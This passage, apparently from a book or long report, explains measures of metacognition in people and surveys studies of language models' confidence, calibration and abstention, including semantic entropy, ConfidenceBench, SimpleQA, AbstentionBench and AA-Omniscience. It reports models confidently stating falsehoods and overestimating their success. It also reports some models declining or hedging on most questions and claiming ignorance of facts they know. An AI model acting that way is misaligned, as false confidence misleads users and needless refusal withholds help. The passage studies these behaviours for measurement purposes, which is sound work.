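The hit rate is how often she says yes when there is a pattern, and the false alarm rate is how often she says yes when there is none. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If she says yes to 84% of the images with a pattern and 16% of those without, z gives about 1 and −1, so her d′ is about 2. If she guesses, her d′ is 0.

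Researchers then look at how well her confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. They calculate the d′ that an ideal observer, who makes perfect use of the evidence when rating confidence, would need to give ratings this informative. The result, meta-d′, measures her metacognitive sensitivity, or discrimination. Dividing it by her actual d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency. If her meta-d′ is 1.4 and her d′ is 2, her efficiency is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this to mean that she has lost 30% of the evidence behind her decisions by the time she rates her confidence.

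The method also separates sensitivity from a general tendency to be confident. A very modest person might give every answer the lowest rating, and a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy would then wrongly make her appear to have no insight. Meta-d′ is much less affected by such habits, although it cannot recover information from ratings that never vary.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compared 17 measures and found that all the traditional ones depend strongly on how well people do the task. Ratios such as meta-d′/d′ depend on it only weakly, but they can become absurdly large when d′ is close to zero.

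### The correlation with intelligence

A meta-analysis of 149 samples from 118 articles (Ohtani and Hisasaka, 2018) found only a weak correlation between metacognition and intelligence. The correlation's strength depended on how researchers measured metacognition. Among the measures that did not observe people during a task, interviews and tests of how accurately people judged themselves correlated relatively strongly with intelligence. Metacognition also predicted academic performance after the analysis controlled for intelligence, so it seems to contribute something that intelligence tests miss.

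Their broad definition covered both what people know about thinking and learning and their skill in regulating it, so a student could score well for knowing good study strategies without being good at spotting her own mistakes. Questionnaires are a particular problem because people have to know how good their self-knowledge is to report it accurately. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) compares questionnaires with task-based measures and finds the questionnaires unreliable.

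McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, applied the newer method to a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and 151 current and former university students chose which of two shapes completed it. They attempted 48 puzzles to measure their skill and then another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The table shows how three aspects of their confidence correlated with their performance.

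| | Correlation with skill on the first 48 puzzles | Correlation with d′ on the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Efficiency (meta-d′/d′) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| General level of confidence | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The students who reasoned better were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This advantage came from having better evidence, not from using it better, since neither correlation for efficiency differed reliably from zero. A small positive link could still be hidden in these figures, because efficiency is calculated by dividing by d′, which tends to lower its correlation with d′.

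Other studies have found similar results. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* (2020) found that, in people from childhood to older age, more than 99% of the variation in metacognitive efficiency was unrelated to performance on the other tests, which included Raven's matrices (a set of grid puzzles) and a test of memory for digits. The researchers note that studies of the "feeling of knowing", the sense that one would recognise an answer one cannot recall, have given different results. There may be several kinds of metacognition, and only some may be independent of intelligence.

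People who are good at judging themselves on one task tend to be good at it on others. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) tested people on memory and on learning which choice was correct when the correct choice changed occasionally. Their metacognitive ability was unrelated to their performance on either task (correlations of −0.03 and 0.06), but it correlated at 0.37 between the two. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that metacognitive efficiency was correlated in five of six pairs of tasks. So there may be a general ability to judge one's own answers, but it doesn't seem to be the same as the ability to find correct ones.

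### The Dunning-Kruger effect

These results are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that incompetent people are the most sure of themselves. The idea comes from *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of participants but thought they had done better than about 62%.

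Kruger and Dunning explained this as a dual burden. People who do not know the rules of grammar make mistakes, and the same lack of knowledge keeps them from noticing the mistakes. Socrates argues similarly in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can tell whether a treatment is right.

Critics argue that much of the pattern could appear for statistical reasons, even if everyone had equal insight into their own ability. One reason is regression to the mean. Some people end up in the bottom quarter partly because they had bad luck on the test. If they estimate their usual ability correctly, they will seem to overestimate themselves, because their estimate is compared with that same unlucky score. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one set of questions to sort people into groups and another to measure their errors. This makes the pattern weaker but does not remove it.

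The other problem is that people have only a vague idea of how they compare with others, and tend to think they are better than average. In an example from Scientific American, the lowest-scoring students thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers, and the highest-scoring thought 68%. Suppose everyone had guessed 65%. The bottom quarter, who on average beat 12.5% of the others, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points. The top quarter, who on average beat 87.5%, would underestimate themselves by 22.5 points. We would see a large Dunning-Kruger effect even though nobody had any insight into how they had done.

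McIntosh and colleagues designed their experiment to test these explanations. They used the first 48 puzzles to measure skill and the other 90 to measure errors in self-assessment, and they still found the effect. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 when students estimated their rank and −0.43 when they estimated their score. Almost all of the effect came from the performance scores. Differences in metacognition did not produce it, and if anything slightly reduced it. This is partly because overestimation is a person's estimate minus her performance. If estimates vary little with skill, the weakest performers will overestimate themselves the most.

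The weakest students were not especially confident, either. Their average confidence rating was about 2.3 out of 4, roughly the same as the best students' rating for the puzzles they got wrong. The familiar pattern also changes when people's estimates are too low on average. On a scale where guessing was 0 and a perfect score was 100, the students' estimates of their own scores averaged 62, but their actual scores averaged 78. The best students underestimated themselves by more than the worst overestimated themselves.

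Some evidence for the dual burden does not depend on people's estimates of their rank. Students who do badly in an exam are worse at saying which of their answers are right. Kruger and Dunning found that people with poor grammar were also worse at grading other people's grammar, which a flattering view of oneself cannot explain. They also reported that teaching people the skill helped them recognise their limitations.

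McIntosh and colleagues agree in part, since the weaker students they tested were less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they reject the claims that poor performers are worse at using the evidence they have and that a lack of insight explains why they overestimate themselves. Training does not settle the dispute, because it improves both people's answers and their evidence about those answers.

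They also allow for exceptions. Someone who has learned a wrong rule and applies it consistently can be both incompetent and highly confident. Like N.N., who was sure that Lincoln was President, he feels no doubt that might lead him to notice his mistake.

### Self-knowledge as a sign or a part of intelligence

Sensitivity is of some use as a sign of intelligence, because a person who can tell which of her answers are right probably has a good grasp of the subject. But efficiency was almost unrelated to how well people reason in the studies that measured both.

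A low correlation between self-knowledge and intelligence may count against treating self-knowledge as part of intelligence, depending on how intelligence is defined. If we group abilities by which test scores rise and fall together, an ability unrelated to the rest looks separate. On Legg and Hutter's definition, self-knowledge belongs if it helps people achieve their goals. Metacognition predicts academic performance over and above intelligence, which mildly supports including it, though this does not prove that better self-knowledge causes better results.

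These studies also provide little evidence about the kind of ignorance that interested Socrates most. The craftsmen in the *Apology* overestimated their wisdom outside their crafts, and an experiment that asks people to rate their answers to one type of puzzle cannot detect that mistake. To detect it, researchers would have to ask experts about subjects outside their field and see whether their confidence fell as much as their accuracy.

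## Experiments that compare a model's confidence with its success

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, which do not always agree. They can ask the model how confident it is, as psychologists usually have to do with people. They can also examine the probabilities it computes as it writes, or ask it the same question many times, without it remembering its earlier attempts, and compare its answers.

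### Ways to measure a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If it is choosing among options A to D and gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 80%. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. One alternative is to take the lowest probability of any token in the answer, which assumes that the answer is only as reliable as its least certain token. But companies often restrict access to these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

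Researchers can prompt any model to give its confidence as a number, such as a probability from 0% to 100%. The model generates this number as text, so the number may depend on how the model interprets the instructions as well as on how uncertain it is.

Researchers can also show a model an answer it has given and ask whether the answer is true. They take the probability it gives to the word "True" as its confidence and call this P(True). For an estimate before the model answers, they use P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, where IK stands for "I know".

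Finally, researchers can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This requires neither the model's probabilities nor its stated confidence, but five answers take about five times as much computation as one.

### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when every answer is a number or a letter. In ordinary prose, two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy, which works as follows:

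1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can check.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p × log₂ p over the groups.

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter. Suppose a model gives five replies when asked for the capital of Australia: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, not Sydney" and "Sydney". A program that compared only the wording would find five different answers and an entropy of 2.32, the highest possible for five replies. Grouped by meaning, four replies say Canberra and one says Sydney, so the entropy is

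−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72

DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups of one, which gives 1.58, the highest possible for three replies.

Like other tests of consistency, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. It can also be high when every answer is correct, as when a model asked several times to name any prime number gives five different ones.

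*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures by using them to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve. The predictions were scored with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "can solve" and "cannot solve". F1 for "can solve" combines the share of problems given that label that the model could solve with the share of problems it could solve that were given that label. F1 for "cannot solve" is calculated in the same way, and a perfect score is 1.

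Measures that used only the question scored at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75. Examining an answer thus improved the score substantially, but using five answers instead of one made almost no difference. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which may add little in mathematics because a final answer can be worded in only a few ways.

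### Two early studies

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models could tell which of their answers were right. It distinguished P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, from P(IK), the probability it assigns, from the question alone, to knowing the answer. Larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models could also learn to estimate P(IK), but these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

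A year later, Zhangyue Yin and colleagues tested whether models could recognise what they did not know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes the test. Yin and colleagues collected questions without a definite answer, such as speculative ones and ones on which scientists disagree, and paired them with answerable questions. They then used a program to look for expressions of uncertainty in the replies of twenty models. They concluded that the models had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions but were much worse at it than people.

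Later researchers changed both the questions and the measure of confidence. A model can recognise that "What is the meaning of life?" has no agreed answer by knowing about the subject, without knowing anything about the limits of its own knowledge. Şenol and colleagues therefore use questions that the model is unlikely to be able to answer, and that either have a definite answer or ask about something that does not exist.

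Other researchers asked finished assistants to state their confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Miao Xiong and others found that this stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite evidence that training on people's ratings distorts a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that token probabilities were well calibrated therefore does not show that a modern assistant is right nine times out of ten when it says "I'm 90% sure."

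### Confidence in single answers

In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues asked 14 models 3,000 questions each. The models had to answer without searching or reasoning at length first. A quarter of the questions were about people, places and works that the researchers had made up, a quarter about events after the models' training, a quarter about obscure but true facts, and a quarter about documents from which the researchers had removed the value the question asked for. After each answer, the researchers asked the model how confident it was.

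Claude 5 Sonnet stated a falsehood without qualification on 16% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini on 65%. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted only each model's unqualified answers into ten bands by stated confidence. They then averaged the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This average, called expected calibration error, ranged from 14 percentage points for Claude 5 Sonnet to 74 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 43% of the questions without qualification and got only about 9% of those answers right, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

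Models that declined or hedged more often were not clearly better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of the questions, more than any other model, but its calibration error on the rest was 42 points. GPT-5.4-mini did so on only 28% but had the second-best calibration error, at 37 points. In the terms used earlier, Haiku was better at control and GPT-5.4-mini was better at monitoring. However, 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link between caution and calibration.

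The test was almost bound to find overconfidence, because its questions were chosen so that most confident answers would be wrong. It also cannot easily distinguish a model that recognises its ignorance from one that is reluctant to answer anything. Şenol and colleagues checked for such reluctance only in the questions about documents. When they restored the missing value, the models reported it correctly 99% of the time, so the models were not simply refusing to answer questions of that kind.

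Their scoring program also undercounted how often the models declined or hedged. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies, and compared with their labels, the program's figure was about 14 points too low on average. The shortfall was smaller for Claude models than for the others. The people's labels ranked the models in a similar order, with the four Claude models still on top.

A broader mix of questions also reveals underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that the models could not have known, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they guessed correctly more often than that. Claude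 Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the exact words of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident about single answers therefore depends on both the model and the question.

### Confidence before a task

Models are more consistently overconfident about tasks they have not yet attempted. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks, and warned them that failure would be a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete.

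Their contract experiment, in which success paid a dollar and failure cost a dollar, also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and found out how it had done on each one it accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut the share it accepted to about half, the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet could already tell, to some extent, which tasks it could do, and although this ability did not improve, Sonnet began to profit from it once it stopped accepting so many contracts.

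Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their own success better once they had started a task. They gave ten models 499 real software problems, allowed up to 70 actions on each, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every action. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they later solved, but they also gained it slowly on problems they later failed. Models that reasoned before acting did no better, and sometimes did worse.

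In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model on much harder tasks. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, including only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already settled or badly stated. The model settled nine of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

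| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances of settling the 87 conjectures averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better, and stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Its ranking of the conjectures was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time could have used the ranking.

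Nine successes are too few to measure discrimination precisely. The model also picked the conjectures, and it was more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated, so we cannot infer from the result how overconfident it would be about conjectures that someone else picked. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a full proof.

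Yang and colleagues had six open models choose, before attempting each mathematics or science problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. To measure what each model could solve, the researchers had it attempt every problem five times. Without special training, the four Qwen3 models had macro F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.53 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.46 in science.

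These scores are poor. A model that could solve 80% of the problems and always chose to solve them would score 0.44 without judging any of them. In mathematics, the test was lenient towards overconfidence because it counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. A model that sensibly declined a problem because it had only a 20% chance of solving it would often have lost credit.

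### What a model remembers from its training period

A model may also have to judge which years it knows about. Economists need to know which years those are when they test its forecasts on past events, because a model that already knows the outcome is not forecasting. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,226 US economic facts dated from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. A model had to pick the right value from three or four options. In a separate question, the options included each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

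To measure knowledge, the researchers used 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27%. They used all 2,226 facts to calculate how often each model claimed to know the answer, so the first two columns below do not cover exactly the same questions.

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it does not |
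|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The three most accurate models claimed to know fewer facts than they got right. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance. GPT-5 underestimated its knowledge most for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%.

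GPT-5 resembles the examinee on English history who believes he is guessing but gives right answers that he once learned. But it may instead be applying a strict standard for what counts as knowing. Someone who faintly recognises one of four share prices could reasonably say "I don't know" and still guess right more often than not. Asking for a probability might distinguish this kind of caution from a failure to recognise one's own knowledge, which a choice between "I know" and "I don't know" cannot do.

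Qian and colleagues also estimated the quarter in which each model's knowledge ended and the quarter in which it stopped claiming to know things. For GPT-5 both were the third quarter of 2024, which matches the date OpenAI gives. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 later facts, so it judged the end of its training period well, even though it misjudged whether it knew many facts from within that period.

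Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy was no better than chance on questions about the period after mid-2021, but it claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. Perhaps the training text contained less about the most recent months, since models are most likely to get rarely mentioned facts wrong. If so, Llama's claims reflected the dates its training text covered rather than what it had learned from that text.

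### Overall ability

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports some quick experiments on what the latest models believe about themselves. Without the usual background instructions, which tell a model its name, Claude and GPT models could identify their family but not their version or size.

Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable and Astra top the index, so Fable's estimate was far too low.

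The models could have corrected this by testing themselves, but they barely changed their estimates even when they were free to search the web and run code. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from descriptions of older models in its training text, and hardly at all from the millions of hard problems it has worked on in training.

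This is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence about single tasks. One explanation is that the two judgements are based on different evidence. A model asked how capable it is may rely on outdated descriptions of AI, whereas a model shown a conjecture can find a promising approach and miss where it will fail. Another is that newer models have become less confident in general. Barkan and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Variengien tested models from late 2026. But the model that overestimated its chances on the conjectures is also from 2026, which favours the first explanation. A direct test would be to ask the same model for both judgements and check whether its score estimate fits its predictions on individual tasks.

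### Whether stronger models judge themselves better

On ConfidenceBench, larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same family and generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5 did better with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), but high effort brought no further gain (0.121).

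But Brier scores also depend on accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Had it stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual confidence ratings improved the score by about 28%. One human volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet, was right only 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% throughout would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's ratings improved the score by half. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, but the volunteer seems to have been the better judge of which answers were right. (One person is of course not enough to say how people in general would do.)

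Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models, including four pairs of an older and a newer model from the same family. In all four pairs, the newer model had a better overall score, which combines caution, avoidance of false answers and calibration. With only four pairs, the chance that all of them would move in the same direction by luck is one in eight.

| Older → newer model | Unqualified false answers | Calibration error (points) |
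|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11% → 11% | 52 → 42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | 13% → 16% | 40 → 14 |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 56% → 49% | 46 → 39 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 65% → 63% | 70 → 37 |

Calibration improved in every pair, sometimes by a lot, but only the Llama models made substantially fewer false statements. GPT-5.4-mini stated much lower confidence than its predecessor but gave nearly as many wrong answers.

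The evidence that more capable models discriminate better is weaker. In the Python experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models also had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. Among the untrained Qwen3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) was no better at choosing which problems to solve than the one with 1.7 billion. Among the OLMo2 models, another open family, the smaller one did better in mathematics, with a macro F1 of 0.74 against 0.67. But macro F1 also depends on how many problems a model can solve, so it is not a fair way to compare models of different ability.

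Among the economic facts from the same period, GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on those it said it did not know. For GPT-5, the gap was only 18 points. GPT-5 knew much more, so its "I don't know" was a less reliable sign of ignorance.

### What a prompt cannot show

Most of these experiments ask a model how confident it is, and the model may not interpret the question as the researchers intended. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 if they had not given a factual answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals followed this instruction. Claude 5 Sonnet often reported 95% or more after declining, apparently because it was confident that declining was right. The researchers left refusals out of their calibration measure because counting those numbers as confidence in an answer would have made a sensible refusal look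 like extreme overconfidence.

Changing the prompt can also change what a model says about its knowledge without changing the knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a date before the event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more often when given the same instruction. GPT-5 may just have been following the instruction, since a person at that date would not have known the outcome. If so, its denials are not evidence about its self-knowledge, and an economist cannot rely on them to show that a forecast is real.

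The formatting of a conversation also affects how models describe themselves. Developers train assistants with hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that these markers made the models more likely to say things like "I'm just an AI". Removing the markers made the models talk more about feelings. This finding isn't about confidence in answers, but it is a reason to be careful with results such as Variengien's, which depend on asking models about themselves.

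Researchers can rely less on a model's descriptions of itself by observing how it acts on its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a test, much like those for animals, in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. The researchers use the model's earlier results to identify the questions that are hard for it, then check whether it delegates those more often.

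Barkan and colleagues likewise found that the models' stated chances of success predicted which contracts they accepted. This suggests that the stated chances reflected what the models expected. But each model had to write its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have made the decision fit the number it had just written. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a stronger test.

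Neither kind of test shows where the confidence comes from. Like the student with the exam statistics, a model could give low confidence to some questions just because they look obscure. To find out whether a model has information about itself in particular, researchers would have to compare its predictions with those of a second model that sees the same questions, and look at cases where the two models know different things.

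## Tests that allow a model to decline

A model that would report 40% confidence if asked may still give its answer, and someone who doesn't ask will see only the answer. Several tests therefore let a model decline and count how often it does. They measure control as well as monitoring, because a model does well only if it acts on its judgment of what it knows.

### Scoring three outcomes

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, the test that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time. One person wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and the question stayed in the test only if their answers matched. The designers, Jason Wei and colleagues, also looked for questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

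It isn't obvious how to turn three outcomes into one score. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives no credit for declining. The share of attempted questions answered correctly has the opposite fault, since a model could score 100% by answering a single question it was sure of. SimpleQA combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. If C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of questions declined, then

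F = 2C / (2C + 2W + D)

In the SimpleQA results reported earlier, o4-mini was right on 21% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5-mini on 43%. GPT-5-mini, which declined most questions, has a slightly higher F-score (23% against 21%), but o4-mini has the higher accuracy.

The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Suppose a model attempts one more question, which it has probability p of getting right. The attempt always adds 1 to the denominator and adds 2p to the numerator on average. In a long test, this raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini would gain from any guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right, while a model with an F-score of 80% would need a 40% chance. The threshold depends on how well the model does on the rest of the test, not on how much harm a wrong answer would cause.

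### Questions that a model should not answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so an ideal model would never decline. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions for which declining is the right response. It draws on 20 datasets and covers several kinds of question:

- **Unknown answers**, such as who first used fire.
- **Missing information**, such as how long a journey takes when the question gives the speed but not the distance.
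- **False premises**, such as when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. (He won only one.)
- **Subjective questions**, such as whether Rome is more beautiful than Paris.
- **Outdated information**, such as who holds an office now, when the model's training ended a year ago.

A model needs different abilities to handle these. It can notice that a distance is missing by thinking about the journey, and it can reject the question about Einstein because it knows about Einstein. Only the last kind directly concerns the limits of the model's own knowledge. In that case the model is like the citizen who had not heard of Lincoln's death, except that the model can infer from the date that its information may be old.

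The best-known result from AbstentionBench is about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports that this training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects the training covered. When a question lacked information, the models tended to use the extra reasoning to invent what was missing. The 24% figure averages only two pairs of models, so it is a rough guide at best.

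Ravikumar's explanation is that training for reasoning usually creates the same incentive to guess as accuracy tests do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems often used in such training, a model gets no reward unless it produces the right number. The habit of always answering may then carry over to questions the model should decline.

Later work gives this explanation some support. A 2026 test called SimpleToolHalluBench gives a model requests for which it has no suitable tool and checks whether it tries to use a tool anyway. According to Ravikumar, training for reasoning made this mistake more common, even when the training used only mathematics problems and no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little, and training the models to avoid the mistake made them less useful.

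Newer models show that training for reasoning need not leave a model bad at abstaining. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before they answer, but GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini declined hardly any. In spring 2026, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had measured. These examples do not compare the same model before and after training for reasoning, so the training may still have made these models worse at abstaining. If so, their developers found ways to make up for it. The AbstentionBench result is best read as a warning about rewarding only correct answers, and its 24% figure may not apply to current models.

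### The three figures of AA-Omniscience

The fullest comparison of recent models comes from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to test whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines when it cannot. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models may not search the web or use any other tool.

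Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

Accuracy = right answers / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%. It fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly, and gives a wrong answer to 70% of those, or about 22% of all questions. So only about one in four of the answers it gives is wrong. Its index is 68.4 − 22.1, or about 46.

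The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, including those the model declined or answered only partly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore answered about 23.8% of all questions wrongly and 2.4% partly. A model can lower its hallucination rate slightly by giving vague answers that count as partial instead of wrong.

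The index applies Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Systems A and B illustrate how the three figures relate to self-knowledge. Each can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. If B declines any questions, it picks them at random.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, declining what it does not know | 60% | 0% | 60 |
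| B, answering everything | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| B, declining half the questions | 30% | 29% | 10 |
| B, declining nine in ten | 6% | 4% | 2 |

B can lower its hallucination rate to 4% without any self-knowledge, by declining most of the test. A low rate is therefore impressive only in a model that also gets many questions right.

### The most accurate models and the most cautious ones

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Models' index scores fell by 2 points on average, but an individual model's hallucination rate could change much more, so rates from the two versions should not be compared.

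The next table gives results on version 1.1 from late October 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong and declined answers, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
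| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 18% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but when it did not answer correctly, it was much more likely than the Gemini models to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers than either Claude model but had the best index because it gave so few wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a hallucination rate of 50%.

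The Intelligence Index, the company's broader ranking, now has a new top three. Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 when it came out on 18 November, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports. These rankings are a poor guide to how readily a model declines questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination only 5%, so a model that cut its hallucination rate from 70% to 10% would gain just 3 points.

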